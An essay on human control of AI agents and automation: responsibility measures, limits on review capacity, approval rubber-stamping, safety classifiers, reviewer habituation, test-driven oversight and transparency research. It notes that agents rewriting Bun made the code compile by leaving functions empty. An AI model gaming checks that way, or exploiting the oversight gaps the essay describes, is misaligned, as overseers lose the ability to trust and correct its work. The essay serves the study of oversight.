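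The radiologists' influence on flagged cases clearly fell. They may have learned that the flags were reliable, which would be good, or become less willing to contradict them, which would be bad. Patient mortality didn't change, but it is an imprecise measure of whether individual diagnoses were right. The averages also hide large differences between colleagues who used the same software. Some rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all.

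### Measuring a person's share of the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes when working with an automated system. They call this contribution causal responsibility, to distinguish it from the duties an organisation assigns to that person. Their main example is a weapon system that finds and classifies targets but needs some human involvement before it fires. Governments often promise to keep a human "in the loop" of such systems, and Douer and Meyer wanted to know how much difference that human makes.

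Imagine an observer who knows everything the AI did with a case and tries to predict the final outcome. If the observer can always predict it, the person added nothing of her own. Douer and Meyer attribute whatever the observer can't predict to the person. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which for an outcome *Z* with possible values *z* is

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) · log₂ *p*(*z*).

Two equally common outcomes have an entropy of 1, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The person's share is the entropy that remains once the observer knows the AI's part, divided by the total:

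Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*).

The vertical bar means "given". *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the pieces of information that the AI collected, *Y*ₐ is its analysis and *Y*ₛ is the action it selected. When the AI only makes a recommendation *Y* and the person makes the final choice *X*, the formula becomes

Resp = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*) = (*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)) / *H*(*X*).

Suppose the insurer's AI recommends paying half of all claims and refusing the other half, and the officer is equally likely to follow either recommendation. Payments and refusals are then equally common, so the total entropy is 1. If she follows the AI in 95% of cases, the remaining entropy is −0.95 · log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 · log₂ 0.05, or about 0.07 + 0.22, so her share is about 0.29.

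| Recommendations the officer follows | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The share differs from the percentage of recommendations she changes. When the share is 70%, she changes fewer than a third of them, but the observer who knows the recommendation can still predict her decision only a little better than by tossing a coin.

Douer and Meyer then work out what share a person should have if she uses the AI as well as possible. They measure the ability of both as sensitivity, which is how well each can tell two kinds of case apart. They assume that the person knows how good the AI is, wants the same results as its designers and has her own information, with errors unrelated to the AI's. Under these assumptions, her share always falls when the AI becomes more sensitive and rises when she does. In their calculations, it drops below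 20% once the AI is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero beyond three times.

In this model, a person loses influence because she gets better results by deferring to the AI, not because she becomes lazy or forgetful. If she kept more influence, more of the decisions would be wrong.

Her share stays larger if she and the AI's designers disagree about which errors are worse. A designer who most fears fraud might set the AI to recommend refusal at the slightest suspicion. An officer who thinks it worse to refuse an honest customer would then have to rely more on her own judgement, even if the AI is better at telling honest claims from false ones. Douer and Meyer calculate that when the AI is three times as sensitive as the person, a large disagreement raises her share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

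The model does not include time, so it gives a person the same share of influence whether the machine waits for her approval (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) or acts unless she stops it (level 6). But if the officer responsible is off sick, the machine does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

### Actual and believed shares

People don't always use an AI as well as possible, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the ideal shares with those of 60 students. The students played factory inspectors who accepted or rejected items by the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. Half of the students had a harder task because the overlap was larger. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified each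 item.

Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87%. Students with the hard task could tell the items apart about as well as the weaker system, and students with the easy task could do so about as well as the stronger one. Afterwards, they rated how much they had contributed, from 1 to 7.

| Task | System | Ideal share | Actual share | Own rating | Sensitivity achieved (best possible) |
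|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 1.1 (1.3) |
| Hard | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 2.0 (2.3) |
| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 2.1 (2.3) |
| Easy | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 2.6 (3.0) |

The students' actual share of influence was fairly close to the ideal in three of the four cases. When the system was much better than the student, however, students should have left nearly everything to it, but they kept almost half of the influence. This made the results worse than the system's own, which had a sensitivity of 2.3, just as people with a superior AI made its results worse in the meta-analysis. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability.

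In a second experiment, 30 students did the same hard task with the stronger system, and their share was nearly the same, at 43%. They also used a version of the system that was set to miss almost no defects, which meant it raised many false alarms. Their share with this version was 85%, compared with an ideal of 73%. When it showed green, the item was fine 99% of the time, but the students still relied on green far less than they should have. The false alarms may have made them trust the system less even where it was reliable.

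Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their own contribution "quite accurately". Students' average ratings of their contribution rose with their actual share of the influence, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six conditions in the two experiments. However, a rating of 2.5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a particular percentage, and the researchers compared ratings with actual shares only after rescaling both. The ratings therefore show that students knew when they had contributed more or less, but not whether those who kept 46% of the influence thought they had kept 46% or 15%.

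The students' opinion of the system also predicted their ratings better than their actual share did. They seem to have reasoned partly that a good system must have done most of the work. An officer who has heard that her AI is excellent might similarly underestimate how often she overrules it.

### When the share misleads

A person with a small share can still have effective control. Suppose the AI is right about 99% of claims. One officer opens every document, works out her own answer and overrules the AI only when it is wrong. Another never opens a file and overrules a random 1% of recommendations. Both follow the AI in 99% of cases, so both have a share of 0.08. The first gets every claim right, while the second gets about 98% right, because nearly all the recommendations she overrules were correct.

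A careless officer could raise her share to 0.88 by overruling 30% of recommendations at random, and about 70% of her decisions would be right. If she overruled 95% of them, she would have the same share as an officer who follows 95%, because an observer could predict her decisions just as well. The formula counts any unpredictability in her decisions as her contribution, whether it comes from knowledge or guessing. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their ideal calculations by assuming that she acts rationally, but it returns when researchers apply the formula to real people.

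Douer and Meyer's argument about control assumes that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility for outcomes. This holds for an officer who couldn't change any outcome, but it is less convincing for the careful officer, who would have stopped a bad payment if the AI had recommended one. A defender of the measure could reply that her ability to intervene matters only when the AI is wrong, and that her share of responsibility reflects how rarely that happens. But those rare cases may be the reason the insurer employs her, and entropy gives a £50 windscreen claim the same weight as a £50,000 fire claim.

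The insurer could tell the two officers apart by reversing the AI's recommendation on some files and seeing what each officer does. The careful officer would reject most of the reversed recommendations, while the careless one would accept almost all of them. This test would also address a second weakness, which is that entropy measures prediction, not causation. When the officer and the AI agree because both have read the same convincing police report, the formula attributes the decision to the AI, even if she would have reached it alone.

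The share also depends on how common each outcome is. Suppose the AI recommends refusing only 5% of claims, and the officer again follows 95% of recommendations of either kind. In 1,000 claims, she confirms about 47 of the AI's 50 refusals and refuses about 47 claims that it recommended approving. Those 47 make up half of all refusals, and her share is now 0.63 instead of 0.29. That seems a fair description of her influence, but it means an agreement rate alone, such as the radiologists' 88% for flagged scans in the second year, can't be converted into a share.

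An insurer would also have to decide what counts as the AI's part. An early demonstration of the model, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), covered one simple system and left more complex automation to later work. In the claims office, the AI collects the whole file before it recommends anything. Suppose the officer reads that file, notices an inflated invoice the AI overlooked, and refuses the claim. Suppose also that she would always judge the same file the same way. An observer who knows only the AI's recommendation can't predict her refusal, so she gets credit for it under the short formula. Under the full formula, the observer also has the file and can predict her decision, so her share is zero.

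## When AI acts faster than people can review

A claims officer who is skilled, attentive and has every reason to check may still be unable to review most of what the AI does. Suppose the insurer replaces its recommendation system with 30 agents that investigate claims. Each agent takes 12 consequential actions an hour, such as ordering an inspection, writing to a customer or releasing part of a payment, for a total of 360 an hour. If the officer needs 90 seconds to review each action, she can review 40 an hour, or 11%. Reviewing every action would take nine people, with no time left for breaks or difficult cases.

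With *N* agents that each take *r* actions an hour, and *t* seconds per review, one person can cover a share of

3600 / (*N* · *r* · *t*).

Faster agents, or more of them, reduce this share even if the officer remains just as skilled. She could raise it by spending less time on each action, but reviewing all 360 alone would leave her ten seconds for each, barely enough to open a garage's quote.

The level of autonomy the insurer has granted determines what happens to the other 320 actions. If every action waits for her approval, as at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the 30 agents complete 40 actions an hour, about as many as three agents working at full speed. If actions go ahead unless she objects, as at level 6, 320 an hour take effect without review. An insurer that wants to avoid both outcomes has to change what she reviews.

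### What each form of review gives up

| What the officer reviews | Reviews per hour | What she can still change | What gets past her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 360 | Any action, before it happens | Errors she fails to spot |
| A random sample | 40 | The sampled actions, and the agents' instructions afterwards | Most individual errors |
| Risky actions only | 36, if software flags one in ten | The flagged actions | Harmful actions that look routine |
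| One plan per agent | 30 | The aim and the limits | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Work in progress, with a right to interrupt | No fixed number | Whatever she notices in time | Anything quick or out of view |

Suppose one action in 100 is harmful and she catches 70% of the harmful ones she reviews. In ten hours the agents take 3,600 actions, 36 of them harmful. A random sample of 400 contains about four of these, and she stops about three. This protects few customers, but she can use the sample to monitor how often the agents' actions are harmful. If the harmful share rose to 5%, she would find about 14 in the same ten hours and could take the agents out of service.

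Reviewing only risky actions works much better if the software can recognise them. If it flags 360 of the 3,600 actions, including 90% of the 36 harmful ones, the reviewer stops about 23 harmful actions. However, she depends on whoever decided what counts as risky, and she learns little about the errors the software misses. She could use her four spare reviews an hour to check unflagged actions, but she would find a harmful one only about once in 225 hours.

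An agent could also learn from its user when to ask. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that records which commands a developer approves, rejects or edits, and uses this record to decide when to consult her. Its designers have not yet tested it in a user study. One risk is that such an agent would treat approvals given out of habit as evidence that it should ask less often.

If she approves one plan per agent per hour, she has 30 items to review, within her capacity of 40. A plan might be to get a second quote, order an inspection if the quotes differ by more than a fifth, and pay up to £2,000. She can lower the limit to £500 or tell the agent to drop the inspection, but she can't see whether the agent later misreads the quote. She now controls the aim and the limits rather than each action, and the limits are secure only if the payment system enforces them. Plans also take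 longer to read than single actions. At five minutes each, she would manage 12 an hour, and the insurer would need two or three people again.

Many developers seem to want this kind of control. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers asked for bounded, observable or reversible agents in 59% of the answers about granting coding agents more autonomy. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access, change or deploy "without having to supervise every action".

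Monitoring with a right to interrupt lets the agents work at full speed, but a supervisor can stop a mistake only if she looks before it becomes permanent. With 30 agents, she could look at each for one minute every half hour. If a mistake takes ten minutes to become permanent, she will look in time in about a third of cases. If the mistake is an instant payment, she has almost no chance of stopping it.

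### Approving commands and approving plans

Coding agents provide the best data on these forms of review because they log what users approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic infers that many users click through the requests without reading them. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The higher rejection rate for plans may mean that people read plans more closely, but plans also contain more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

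For a coding study, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A classifier, software that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review to the classifier's would have helped very little.

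The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, but they weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. The 89% also leaves out any harmless commands the classifier blocks by mistake. And Anthropic was testing its own product, which it had a commercial interest in making less intrusive.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making this classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Software therefore makes the first selection of risky actions, and only those are reviewed. This shifts some control from the user to Anthropic and to the administrators who can add rules. Anthropic still recommends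 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A meaningless approval step wastes an organisation's time and, worse, makes the agent look less autonomous than it is. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice as autonomous as one that acts alone. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting wrong proposals that the system intercepts before they take effect. For agents that work alone and hand over to a person when they run into trouble, it proposes measuring how long the person takes to respond and then to regain competent control.

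### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

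The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The cautious estimate of AI's contribution is smaller, at 1.46 times, because output was rising across the company anyway. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The table applies the human-review shares to the growth in volume, assuming the starting shares are from early 2025.

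| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers still did careful work. Together they commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. The rest of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or had no human review. Reviewers may have read the ones they silently approved carefully, but the company's records don't show whether they did.

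The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. A stable merge rate is weak evidence about quality, because the reviews that determine what gets merged had become lighter.

Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge. If lighter review had let through many changes that crashed the product, developers would probably have reverted a lot of them. They did not, so a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely. But before reverting a faulty change, someone has to notice the fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it. Suppose 4% of changes used to be faulty and developers reverted half of them. If 8% are now faulty and developers revert a quarter, the revert rate is 2% both times. Someone who never read a change may well take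 longer to trace a fault to it. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can also go unnoticed for years.

Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones. But they found, mildly reassuringly, that after accounting for how busy developers were, those whose AI-written changes had just been merged were no more likely to follow up with a fix than with a new feature.

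Flat revert rates might mean that the skipped reviews would have caught very little, or that the automated reviewers caught the same faults. In either case, the company may have lost little quality. But fewer of its people have read its code, and revert rates don't measure the knowledge that review spreads among colleagues.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, between the first and second half of each person's reviews. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

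Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, and the longer waits suggest a backlog. However, they did not measure code quality directly. Better agents would produce most of the same pattern, because good code needs fewer comments and an improvement in agents would not raise approval of human code. They attribute the change to reviewers' experience rather than to the passage of time, but both increase together for every reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate.

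### Approving more and interrupting more

As Claude Code users gain experience, they move from approving each action to interrupting the agent, according to Anthropic figures reported by Blockchain News. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message.

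Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual. But interruptions would probably rise even if users were no more watchful. Once users switch off approval requests, they can no longer object by refusing one, so they have to interrupt if they want to object while the agent is working. Longer turns would also give users more time to interrupt each one. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

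*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real sessions with coding agents, suggests that the number of objections users raise may reveal little about the security of the code. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, a stable rate over time, and pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. They did so about equally often whether they wrote some of the code themselves or left all of it to the agent. Yet the code contained 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines when the agent wrote everything, compared with 0.15 when the two worked together and 0.12 when people wrote alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, but this gap is what one would expect if users object only to faults they can see.

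Whether people lose control by shifting to interruption therefore depends on the work. If an agent spends 20 minutes drafting a letter that the officer can read as it appears, interrupting may give her as much effective control as approving each paragraph. She loses control when the agent sends payments, because she sees a problem only after the money has gone. To find out which case is more typical of Claude Code, researchers would need to know what each interruption prevented and which harmful actions nobody interrupted.

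### Tests in place of reading

In May 2026 one engineer supervised the rewriting of a large program that he could not have read line by line. Jarred Sumner is the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used Claude to translate 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. He ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. (He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

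The finished change added just over a million lines. At one second per line, reading it would have taken 280 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which run the program and check that it does what it should. They made more than a million checks on each of the three systems for which he gives figures. The tests were written in TypeScript, a third language, so they could check both the old program and the new one. Before merging the code, he confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

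Sumner also had two more copies of Claude review each change. He showed them only the change, without the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and told them to assume the change was wrong. He spent most of his own time reading the agents' output and correcting the process that produced the code. For instance, when agents got the program to compile by leaving functions empty, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. He had tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, and he read many of the old and new files side by side.

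This left him with little control over individual lines but a good deal over the result. He set the aim, wrote the rules with Claude's help, could stop the work at any time and decided whether to merge it. Merging the code did not release it, which left time to find faults. Claude Code began using the new version in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed its presence by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program.

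Every test had passed, but the rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One involved a line in the old program that checked a condition and also added a file to a list. Rust removes checks of that kind from release versions, so the step that added the file was lost too. Debug versions kept the line and worked correctly. Tests can replace reading the code only for the behaviour they cover, in the version they run.

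The project was also unusually well suited to testing, because the new program was supposed to behave like the old one. Someone adding a new feature has no old version to compare it with, and an agent that writes both the feature and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. The insurer could run its 30 agents on last year's claims and compare their payments with the officers'. That would show how closely the agents match the officers, but an agent that caught a fraud the officers had missed would fail the test.

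## How greater capability can increase human control

Jarred Sumner relied on tests to rewrite Bun. Those tests were software, and they gave him more control over a million lines of code than reading the code could have. Better software can increase a person's control by carrying out commands more reliably, offering more ways to respond, being easier to understand, or stopping to ask when it is likely to be wrong. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others, and any of them can reduce control instead.

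### Carrying out commands more reliably

A driver who brakes hard on a wet road may lock the wheels. A locked wheel slides more or less straight on, whichever way the driver points it. Anti-lock brakes measure how fast each wheel is turning, and many times a second they release and reapply the pressure on any wheel that is about to lock. The driver can keep her foot down and still steer around an obstacle. She couldn't adjust each wheel's brake separately herself, because she has one pedal for all four. On gravel or deep snow, however, locked wheels dig in and can stop a car sooner, so anti-lock brakes may lengthen the stop.

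Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within limits such as the angle at which its wings stall. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back, and the software stops raising the nose before the wings stall. She gets nearly all the lift the wings can produce without having to judge how close they are to stalling. But the protection depends on sensors, and Air France 447 lost it when the crew most needed it because the speed readings disagreed.

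When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, briefly takes full control and pulls the aircraft up. Fighter pilots can pass out in hard turns or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashing an undamaged aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system's first save came in 2014, when it recovered an aircraft a split second before impact during a steep strafing attack. Edwards Air Force Base describes another case, in which the system flew a trainee out of danger after he lost consciousness.

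The trainee was unconscious, so the system couldn't have increased his control at that moment, but it kept him alive to take the controls again. When a pilot is awake but staring at a target, the system overrides his inputs to serve his much stronger wish to survive.

Auto GCAS can do this without taking much control away from pilots because its designers defined its job narrowly. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, states that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Pilots who pull up in time never notice it. They can also override it, according to Defence Blog. The system doesn't need to infer a pilot's intent, since no pilot of a healthy aircraft wants to hit the ground.

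Lockheed Martin reports that Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to ground collisions and claims that the system can prevent 98% of them, which implies that it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths. This estimate relies on a projection by the laboratory that developed the system, and a measured fall in deaths would be better evidence.

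Still, these saves are easier to believe than most claims about prevented accidents, because an F-16 diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot will almost certainly crash. The number of saves is weaker evidence of prevented crashes when pilots were awake and might have pulled up unaided. It also leaves out needless activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

A payment system that blocks duplicate invoices could give the claims officer something similar. She never wants to pay an invoice twice, and software can detect duplicates almost perfectly. No software detects staged accidents as reliably, though she never wants to pay for those either. A cruder rule, such as blocking every payment above the value of the car, would also stop a legitimate bill for a hire car, and she would have less control than before if she couldn't override it.

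### Responding to more varied situations

In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby showed that how well anyone can control a situation is limited by the number of different responses available to them, relative to the number of different disturbances they face. He called this the law of requisite variety.

Suppose garages overcharge the insurer by £0, £100, £200, £300, £400 or £500. The officer wants to pay exactly the fair price and must never pay less. If she can only approve an invoice or cut it by £300, the best she can do is approve the three smaller overcharges and cut the three larger ones. The insurer then overpays by £0, £100 or £200. Six disturbances and two responses leave three possible results, and no cleverness on her part can reduce that number. In general,

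number of results ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

The rule holds when the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different results, as it does here. To get the same result every time, a fair payment, she needs six responses. An AI that drafts an itemised counter-offer for any amount would provide them.

She also has to know which response to use. If she can tell only that an overcharge is "up to £200" or "£300 and above", she has to apply the same cut to every invoice in a group. Although she now has six cuts to choose from, she will still overpay by £0, £100 or £200.

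The AI might help with this too, by comparing each invoice with other garages' prices. Suppose it displays the parts and their usual prices, so she can see that the bill is £400 too high. She can then distinguish all six cases and respond to each. If it displays only "cut £400", she and the AI together can still respond correctly to all six cases, but she can tell a £400 overcharge from a £300 one only by believing the number. If the AI misreads a rare part and recommends cutting £400 when the overcharge is £300, she has no way to notice. Payments may be equally accurate in both versions most of the time, but her effective control is much weaker in the second.

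Ashby expected people to work around their own limits by building machines that regulate things for them. Sumner did this with 64 copies of Claude and a set of tests that distinguished working code from broken code. The 19 faults that the tests missed were in places where they did not make this distinction.

Some experiments suggest that one person can manage more with the right help. *Teaming With Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025) reviews several in which people controlled a simulated industrial process or supervised several drones at once. People coped better with surges of work, and detected more or decided more accurately, when the amount of automated help varied with demand than when it was fixed. These gains in performance don't by themselves show greater human control, since the officer's "cut £400" screen would also improve performance.

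### Making the system easier to understand

Developers can also use extra capability to show people what a system is doing. The system can display an estimate of how likely it is to be right, explain a recommendation, preview an action or make the action reversible. Human factors researchers call much of this transparency.

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that, in this meta-analysis, transparency had a large positive effect on the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium one on their speed. It also raised their situation awareness and made them depend more on the automation. This greater dependence complicates the result, because people who depend more on a good aid will score better even if they have learned nothing about when it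 is wrong.

Rajabiyazdi, however, combined ten studies and couldn't conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* also describes earlier work in which more transparency didn't consistently help. But *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports benefits for licensed nuclear crews when the automation ran individual parts of the plant.

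Explanations of individual AI recommendations seem to add very little. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies of people choosing between two answers and rated each study's risk of bias, checking, for instance, whether the researchers had assigned participants to groups at random and whether they had excluded any afterwards.

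| Comparison | Standardised difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 |
| – in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| – in studies with some concerns | 0.11 |
| – in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

People did much better with AI and explanations than with no AI, but nearly all of the improvement came from the AI rather than the explanations. If people's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, the explanations' effect of 0.09 standard deviations means less than one extra correct decision in 100. The effect in the most careful studies could be zero. Excluding the four studies with a high risk of bias lowers the overall average to 0.07, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.06). No type of explanation clearly did better than the others.

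Haag's comparison may understate the value of transparency, because some of the systems he counted as "AI alone" already displayed a confidence score. His results may also differ from Sargent's because Sargent and colleagues included displays of the raw data behind a recommendation, which people can use to reach their own view. A typical explanation in Haag's studies instead lists the features that pushed the AI towards its answer.

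### Whether transparency helps people catch errors

An explanation should help the officer reject more wrong recommendations. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted 94% of correct recommendations with a highly transparent aid and 88% with a less transparent one, but they were no better at rejecting wrong ones. Even with the highly transparent aid, they rejected fewer wrong recommendations when the aid was more reliable. Explanations didn't help with errors in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* either. They raised people's trust in the aid from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale, but people followed 71% of its wrong recommendations, with no difference between those who saw explanations and those who didn't.

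Pharmer and colleagues got a more encouraging result in the first of their two experiments. They asked 72 students to steer a ship away from a collision with advice from an aid that was right about 28 of 32 turns. The instructions explained that the aid considered safety, efficiency and navigation rules, which normally require a ship to pass behind the other one. The aid in an earlier study had ignored those rules. Compared with that study, students accepted more of the aid's left turns, which break the rules (61% vs. 48%), but fewer of its wrong recommendations (68% vs. 85%).

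A good explanation should produce this pattern, but the comparison is between two separate studies, and the aid changed along with the instructions. So students may have responded to better advice rather than to a better understanding of it. Each student also saw only four wrong recommendations.

In the second experiment, about half of 56 students saw a rating of the aid's confidence in each recommendation. They accepted 75% of the recommendations, compared with 72% for students who saw no ratings. When the aid was wrong, they followed it 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

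The ratings may have been at fault, because they varied much less than the aid's actual accuracy did:

| Difficulty of the problem | Stated confidence | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% |

A student who saw "78%" had to find out from experience that advice with that figure was never wrong. Stated uncertainty can't direct people's attention if it looks much the same for safe and doubtful recommendations.

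### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can also make people trust an answer they should have rejected. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* with 200 people who judged whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Each person judged 12 cars and could change an answer after seeing the AI's. About half also saw how much the car's features had contributed to the AI's estimate. The researchers had tampered with the AI's data so that it was right only half the time. Participants got no feedback, so they couldn't easily discover this.

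The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. They then estimated the link between this and how transparent people found the AI.

| Path from perceived transparency to giving up correct answers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence (0.796 × 0.265) | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible for the result (0.664 × 0.327) | +0.217 |
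| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent were less likely to be misled. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with being misled more often. These associations were strong enough that, overall, people who found the AI more transparent were misled more often.

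The experiment suggests how explanations might mislead people, but it doesn't establish that they did. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the task, when someone who had just followed the AI several times might have rated it as competent to justify doing so. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with giving up correct answers, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200.

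Under the checking rule, both effects can occur at once. With the 90% accurate AI, a check saved the officer 7 on average but cost her 10, so she didn't do it. An explanation that points to the wrong part number on line 6 of the invoice might reduce the cost to 5, and then she would check. But if the explanation also convinces her that the AI is right 95% of the time, she would expect a check to save only 3.5, which is less than 5, so she would still skip it.

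So an explanation is most useful when she can check it more easily than the answer itself. She can check "The part number on line 6 belongs to another model" in twenty seconds. "The rust under the dent shows that the damage is old" sounds just as expert, but she would have to study the photograph to find out whether the rust is really mud.

Designers can also give people the information without the advice. *Deciphering automation transparency* points out that designers have usually added transparency to a recommendation, which may reduce people's agency and encourage automation bias. The insurer could instead display the usual price of every part and leave the payment box empty. The officer would still choose the action, the step whose automation did the most harm in the experiments on taking over, but she would lose some of the benefit of a good recommendation.

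Previews and reversible actions rely less on persuasion, because they show her what will happen or let her undo it. They require a capable system, since a preview is useful only if it predicts the consequences correctly. They also give her time to catch mistakes. With 30 agents, each checked every half hour, she could stop only about a third of the mistakes that became permanent after ten minutes. If the payment system held every payment for 30 minutes, she would see each mistaken payment while it was still reversible. She would still have to recognise the mistake, and a delay would not help with a letter the customer had already read.

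### Handing decisions back

With adaptive automation, the division of work between a person and a machine changes with the situation. The insurer's AI might prepare files on a quiet day and start paying small claims by itself when the queue gets long.

Johnson's meta-analysis covers 35 studies of such systems published since 2000. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, the systems reduced workload (*g* of about 0.50), improved performance (0.35) and improved failure handling and related measures such as situation awareness (0.30). These figures are only approximate, and all three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 in each direction, which is unlikely for such different outcomes. The comparison group also mixes fixed automation with manual work, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation at all.

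Systems that changed in response to the person's state, such as signs of overload, did best. Those that responded to events in the task came next, and those that responded to the person's mistakes did worst. Some people found the last kind stressful. An operator who is about to correct a small error may not want the system to take over the task.

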